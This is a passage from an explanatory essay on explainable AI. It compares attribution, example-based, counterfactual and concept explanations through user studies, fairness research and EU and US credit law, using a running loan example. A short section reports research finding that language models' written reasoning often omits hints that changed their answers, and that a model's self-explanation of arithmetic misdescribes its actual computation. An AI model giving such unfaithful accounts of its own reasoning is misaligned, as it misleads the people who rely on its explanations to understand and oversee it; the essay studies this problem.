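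The scheme also doesn't account for human concepts. TCAV's row would be the same if a random collection of pictures replaced the pictures of stripes. So Räz's types complement the three kinds but don't replace them.

Some explanations also contain others. Räz observes that anyone who has a complete account of a model's inputs and outputs can work out every counterfactual from it. For the loan decisions, the rule "approve if income − 2 × debt is at least 20" gives the debt of 9, the income of 44 and all the combinations in between. A few counterfactuals don't give the complete account, but they are more useful when the model is so complex that nobody can understand the complete account, as may happen.

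### When a language model explains itself

Language models can also explain their own answers in writing. If a language model had refused the loan, it might write, "Your debt was too high," "I would have approved you with a debt of 9," or "You seem financially strained." The first is an input-output explanation, the second is a counterfactual and the third is a concept-based explanation. All three are written text, but Speith treats format as a separate dimension, so it doesn't determine the kind. These explanations are unusual because the model writes them itself, without a separate method querying it or reading its activations. Like any other output of the model, they may be false.

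There is evidence that such accounts are often incomplete or wrong. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When models changed their answers to match a hint, their written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the attribution-graph research, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and its explanation described the school method of carrying the 1. The graph instead showed one path estimating the sum's approximate size and another computing its last digit. Newer models have replaced all three, and their percentages may differ.

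Other researchers ask whether models can observe their internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the evidence so far is insufficient. They require that a model's report depend on its internal states in a way the input alone couldn't explain, and that the model represent something about those states rather than merely use them.

Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well as the models. When the team made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common answer. So the models could have predicted the original labels from the text alone, without using any information about their internal states.

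In other experiments, researchers had added a concept's direction to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed. Singh and colleagues added a control in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported that their activations had been tampered with in this control too, even when the instructions explained the difference between the two cases. The models seem to have detected something unusual without identifying what it was.

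An explanation can still be faithful without introspection in this strict sense. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Plunkett and others, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models reported those weights accurately, and strong controls made it unlikely that they had inferred them from the input. The reports may have drawn on information stored during training rather than on observation of the models' own calculations. Someone who only wants to know which features mattered can ignore that distinction as long as the report is right.

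How we check a statement therefore depends on its content. If a model writes that debt was decisive, we can change the debt and run the model again. If it offers a counterfactual, we can submit that case in a new conversation. If it writes that it treated the applicant as financially strained, we need to find that concept in its activations and test whether altering the concept changes the answer.

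### Boxes or labels?

People who agreed about how every method works would still classify explanations differently, because they also sort them by purpose. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes explanations that expose a model's mechanism, make an output understandable, support stable expectations about the model, or justify its use in a social setting. Yao sorts explanations by the change they help someone make. The same list of important features might help a developer find a fault but give an applicant no useful advice, so its place in the classification would depend on the reader.

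The three kinds of explanation work better as labels that can be combined than as exclusive categories. Classifying CRP as only an attribution method, a concept method or an example method would hide part of what it tells the user. The labels are useful mainly because each comes with its own test, and a method has to pass the test for every label it has. A claim about inputs should predict what happens when the inputs change. An example should be related to the decision in the way the explanation describes, whether that is similarity, influence or a different output. A concept needs a name that people will understand correctly, and evidence that the model uses it.

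The lender could give one explanation that fits all three labels: "The model took off 10 points because you are financially strained, as it did for an applicant with income 36 and debt 11, and it would not have done so if your income had been 40." The model did take off 10 points, the other applicant lost 10 points too, and an income of 40 would have avoided the deduction. But the accuracy of these claims does not make "financially strained" a less doubtful name for the hidden unit.

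## Which kind helps whom, and with what?

An accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. Suppose a loan officer sees a model's recommendation and an explanation for each applicant, then makes the final decision. The explanations might please the officer, help them predict the model's recommendations, improve their decisions, or help them notice more of the model's errors. Researchers have measured all four outcomes, and an explanation that does well on one often does badly on another.

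### What people like

People's ratings of their own understanding and trust seem fairly easy to improve. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested text that a language model wrote to accompany seven types of visual explanation, including SHAP, LIME and saliency maps. The text raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of trust by 0.26 points. Ratings rose more among people with less experience of such explanations. The study measured only perceptions, so it doesn't show that people understood the models better.

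People also rate some kinds higher than others. *MetaExplainer* (2025) describes a system that produces several types of explanation, and its users gave the case-based ones the lowest average score on all four questions. Case-based explanations averaged 3.00 out of 5 for helping users understand the system correctly, while the other types averaged between 3.48 and 4.08. But about 93% of users still rated case-based explanations neutral or better overall, about the same share as for the other types.

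An explanation that people find difficult may still help them. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), some participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, but counterfactuals came closer than any other type of explanation to improving decisions. The same pattern appeared in the user study of CRP, which combines attributions with concepts.

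### Predicting the model

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this idea to test explanations with 32 students and two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. Students predicted each network's outputs before and after seeing explanations, so the change in their accuracy measures what the explanations added. Some tests used new cases, and others used edited versions of the explained cases. Each network was wrong on half the cases, so a student who always gave the right answer would match the network's output only half the time.

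The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns contain the same answers as the first two, grouped by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly fixes the output) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Steps to a counterfactual | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
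| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME's on the income data and the prototypes' on edited cases. About one in 20 would reach significance by chance even if no method worked. The estimates are also uncertain by around 10 points either way, so the study could have missed a useful effect. The prototypes came from a separate model that classifies each input by its closest prototype, so their result doesn't count as a success for post-hoc explanation.

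Hase and Bansal could learn little from the students' ratings about which explanations worked. On the income data, the combined explanations had the second-highest average rating, 5.1 out of 7, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction, so there may be no link.

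Even perfectly faithful explanations may not make a system predictable. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) invented a system that advises people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual, and wrote its explanations by hand. One group of participants saw rules, such as a temperature above which the system advises a higher dose. Another saw examples of past situations, and a third saw no explanations. None of the 45 participants had diabetes. The rules helped people identify the decisive factor but not predict the advice in new situations. The examples helped with neither. People who saw rules also thought they understood the system better, but across all participants, the correlation between how well people thought they understood the system and how often they predicted its advice correctly was −0.007.

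The advice may have been too intuitive for explanations to add much, since people without them already identified the decisive factor nearly 70% of the time. Several participants also said they had trouble applying the explanations to new situations, a problem that more faithful explanations wouldn't solve.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared feature attributions put into words with the reasoning that language models write themselves. The written reasoning made the models' answers to altered questions easier to predict. However, another language model, GPT-5-mini, made the predictions, and it's unclear how closely they match what people would predict. Written reasoning can also help with prediction while omitting something that influenced the answer, such as the hints in Anthropic's experiments.

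People can also try to predict a network's inner activity, which matters for naming concepts. A popular way to show what a part of a network responds to is to have an algorithm adjust a synthetic image until that part's activation is as high as possible. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared these synthetic images with ordinary photographs that also produce high activations. Participants studied one kind or the other, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the same part of the network more.

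Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. With only one reference image, the figures were 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people. To measure the best possible performance, Borowski and colleagues always paired a new photograph that produced a very high activation with one that produced a very low activation. People would probably do worse on less extreme cases. Still, real examples are probably the better starting point for naming a unit.

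### Better decisions without better judgment

The 2026 studies of decision-making mostly concern explanations in ordinary language. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They didn't help people override incorrect advice. People did so 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

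People therefore made slightly better decisions overall, but not because they could tell good advice from bad. Anything that makes people follow an AI more often will improve their decisions if the AI is usually right. If we take the percentages at face value, these explanations would make people more accurate whenever the AI was right more than about a third of the time.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations from a language model made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed.

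The format and the reader's experience also matter. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared text, bar charts, highlighting and no explanation. The table shows how often people trusted the AI's suggestions in three of the groups.

| Explanation and reader | Trusted correct suggestions | Trusted wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, some AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |
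| Bar chart, some AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Inexperienced readers of text explanations trusted wrong suggestions almost as often as correct ones. Experienced readers were much more discriminating with text, but with bar charts they trusted wrong suggestions more often than correct ones. A lender that tested text explanations only on its own data scientists could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

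In a second experiment by Van der Waa and colleagues, another 45 people made insulin decisions with advice from a system that was right two-thirds of the time. People followed the advice more often when it was explained with rules or examples than when it had no explanation, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved their decisions.

### When examples reveal errors

Some examples do help people notice errors. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people either to judge whether someone earned over $50,000 or to identify a person's profession from a short biography. Participants first decided alone, then saw the same cases with an AI's predictions. Half of the cases came with LIME weights and half with the two most similar training cases, each shown with both the AI's prediction for it and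 the true answer.

| Condition | Income: correct decisions | Biographies: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person, AI and LIME weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person, AI and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People who were shown similar cases did better than either people or the AI did alone. Chen and colleagues found one reason by recording participants as they thought aloud. If the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, people took this as a warning. This happened 23 times, and the AI was wrong about the new case every time. People gave the right answer in 20 of the 23. When the AI was wrong but the similar cases didn't give this warning, people were right in only 14 of 55.

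LIME weights gave no such clear warning, and they seemed to interfere with people's own judgment. When people had answered correctly on their own and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer only about 42% of the time with LIME weights. With similar cases, they kept it 50% of the time on the income task and 75% on the biographies task.

The study was small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and Chen and colleagues describe the numbers as exploratory. The similar cases also came with true answers, which LIME weights don't include. The advantage may therefore come more from seeing whether the AI got those cases right than from their similarity. An earlier study by Wang and Yin fits this interpretation, because it used only examples the AI had got right and found no advantage for them.

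The loan officer could get the same kind of warning about an approval if the model had approved two similar borrowers who then defaulted. A warning about a refusal would be much harder to give, because the lender usually doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Five participants had no preference, and the rest split about evenly between LIME weights and similar cases. Seven of the 11 who preferred the weights made better decisions with similar cases. Some liked the weights because they were quicker to read, which may have contributed to the worse decisions.

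### Examples and heatmaps for images

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested showing people similar cases without the AI's record on them. It asked 320 lay people whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with the predicted label. The classifier had mislabeled two-thirds of the images, so the test was largely about noticing errors. Half of the mislabeled images contained tiny changes designed to fool the classifier.

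| Shown in addition | ImageNet (1,000 varied categories) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmap in the fourth row is a control that highlights the most noticeable object in the picture and contains no information about the classifier. People did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM may have done little more in this task than highlight an object people can find for themselves.

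Similar images helped with ImageNet because people could often see that the picture being classified didn't belong with them. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, for instance, the lorikeets shown for comparison had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Most people can't tell similar dog breeds apart, so on that task the images made wrong labels look more convincing.

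This depended on the mix of images. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the images designed to fool the classifier and weighted the rest by how common they are, people shown similar dog images were right 82.9% of the time, slightly more often than the classifier alone (81.1%). People shown heatmaps did worse than the classifier.

In a follow-up on ImageNet, six machine-learning researchers who were shown similar images averaged 76.7% accuracy, and five who were shown Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%. Common automatic scores for heatmaps, which measure whether they highlight the right object, had a correlation of at most 0.22 with people's accuracy.

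Feature-based explanations help with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment on detecting deceptive text and found that all three types of explanation in it reliably improved people's accuracy.

There is less evidence about concepts. Furby et al. (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found no earlier papers that evaluated concept bottleneck models in real-world tasks or showed that people and models do better together when people correct the predicted concepts. CRP's user study tested a task closer to debugging a model than to making decisions with its help.

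### Is a similar case a fair reason?

Most of these experiments put people in the loan officer's position. Research on perceived fairness puts them closer to the applicant's. In a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues, people judged loan and car insurance decisions explained in four styles. The case-based style described one similar past customer. People found decisions explained this way less appropriate, and the process less fair, than when the explanation described changes that would have altered the result, as a counterfactual does. For loans, they also thought the outcome was less deserved.

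Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, argues partly on this basis that nobody should use similar cases to explain a model unless the model itself decides by comparing cases. An earlier study by Dodge and others also found that people judged case-based explanations of reoffending predictions the least fair. One such explanation read, "The training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended". One participant objected that a defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. In 16% of the test cases the explanation contradicted the prediction, because fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted outcome.

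Dodge has three further objections. Distance between cases can mean very different things near a decision boundary and far from it. A few examples can't justify a decision. And showing people the training data may violate someone's privacy.

In *Case-Based Explanation*, Leake (2022) replies that Binns and colleagues tested one simple version of case-based explanation in an unsuitable setting. Car accidents are partly a matter of luck, so one driver's accident is weak evidence of a similar driver's risk. The effect also appeared mainly when people could compare several explanation styles, so it may matter less when they see only one. Leake describes two improvements. The system can choose cases using the factors the model relies on, as twin systems do, and it can explain why a case is relevant.

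With both improvements, the loan applicant would hear about the refusal at income 40 and debt 12 instead of the one at 37 and 13, and why it matters: "This person owed the same as you and earned 2 thousand more." Leake adds that any version may help someone trust a particular answer, but that trusting the system requires cases chosen using the model's own factors. Leake's argument answers Dodge's claim that similar cases are always a bad way to explain other kinds of model, but without an experiment it doesn't show that applicants would find the better versions fair.

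A low fairness rating doesn't always count against an explanation, though both sides treat it as if it does. Someone who learns that only six of ten identical people reoffended has good reason to doubt a confident prediction about an eleventh. An explanation that hid this weak evidence might get a higher rating, but it would leave a court worse off.

### Different readers

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) suggests matching explanations to what people need them for. Developers and researchers mostly want to know whether a system works as intended, so they need explanations tied to its internal states. Users and people concerned with ethics care more about what the system does, and examples often suit them. The paper warns that a saliency map that highlights nothing recognisable may make a system seem alien to them.

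This is a conceptual argument, and the experiments support only part of it. Similar images helped both lay people and machine-learning researchers with ImageNet but didn't help with dog breeds, so familiarity with the subject may matter more than the reader's role. Similar cases with known outcomes look most promising for the loan officer. The applicant can't overrule the model, and so gains little from noticing its errors without also being able to challenge the decision, which depends largely on the law.

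### What the law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. A complex formula would not be enough. A company that says the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

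The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the lender could write, "We would have approved you with a debt of 9 or an income of 44." The lender would be safer if it also explained how the score combines income and debt, because two counterfactuals don't describe a procedure. A surrogate is riskier, because a lender using the narrow local one would tell the applicant to earn 16 thousand more, which isn't true of the procedure "actually" used. A similar case alone probably wouldn't satisfy the court either. If the lender wrote "you seem financially strained," it would need to define the phrase.

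The right applies to decisions that are solely automated. A 2023 ruling by the same court extended this to credit scores on which a lender relies heavily, but the right may not apply when a loan officer really makes the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could apply in that case. It covers significant decisions that someone makes using a high-risk AI system, and systems that assess people's creditworthiness are generally high-risk. The applicant can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

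None of the three kinds of explanation can fully satisfy Article 86 by itself, because none covers what the officer did with the score. The lender might write, "The model recommended refusal because your debt was too high for your income, and an officer reviewed your file and agreed." An input-output explanation or a counterfactual could supply the first half of that sentence.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring until December 2027. The postponed chapter does not include Article 86, but it does include the rules that define a high-risk system, so applicants may not be able to rely on Article 86 before then.

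In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary says these must be factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. A lender can't just say that the applicant missed the pass mark. Feature attribution fits this rule well because it ranks the inputs. A concept such as "financially strained" would probably be too vague, and an example of a similar case doesn't identify a factor.

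Under the commentary, a lender may also choose the reasons in more than one way. It may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants, which amounts to choosing a baseline. If people who just pass resemble the earlier baseline with income 60 and debt 20, income is the only reason for the refusal. If applicants in general resemble the one with income 50 and debt 5, debt ranks first by Shapley value.

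The lender also doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that listed only "income" and "debt" could therefore meet the American rule without telling the applicant that owing 3 thousand less would have been enough.
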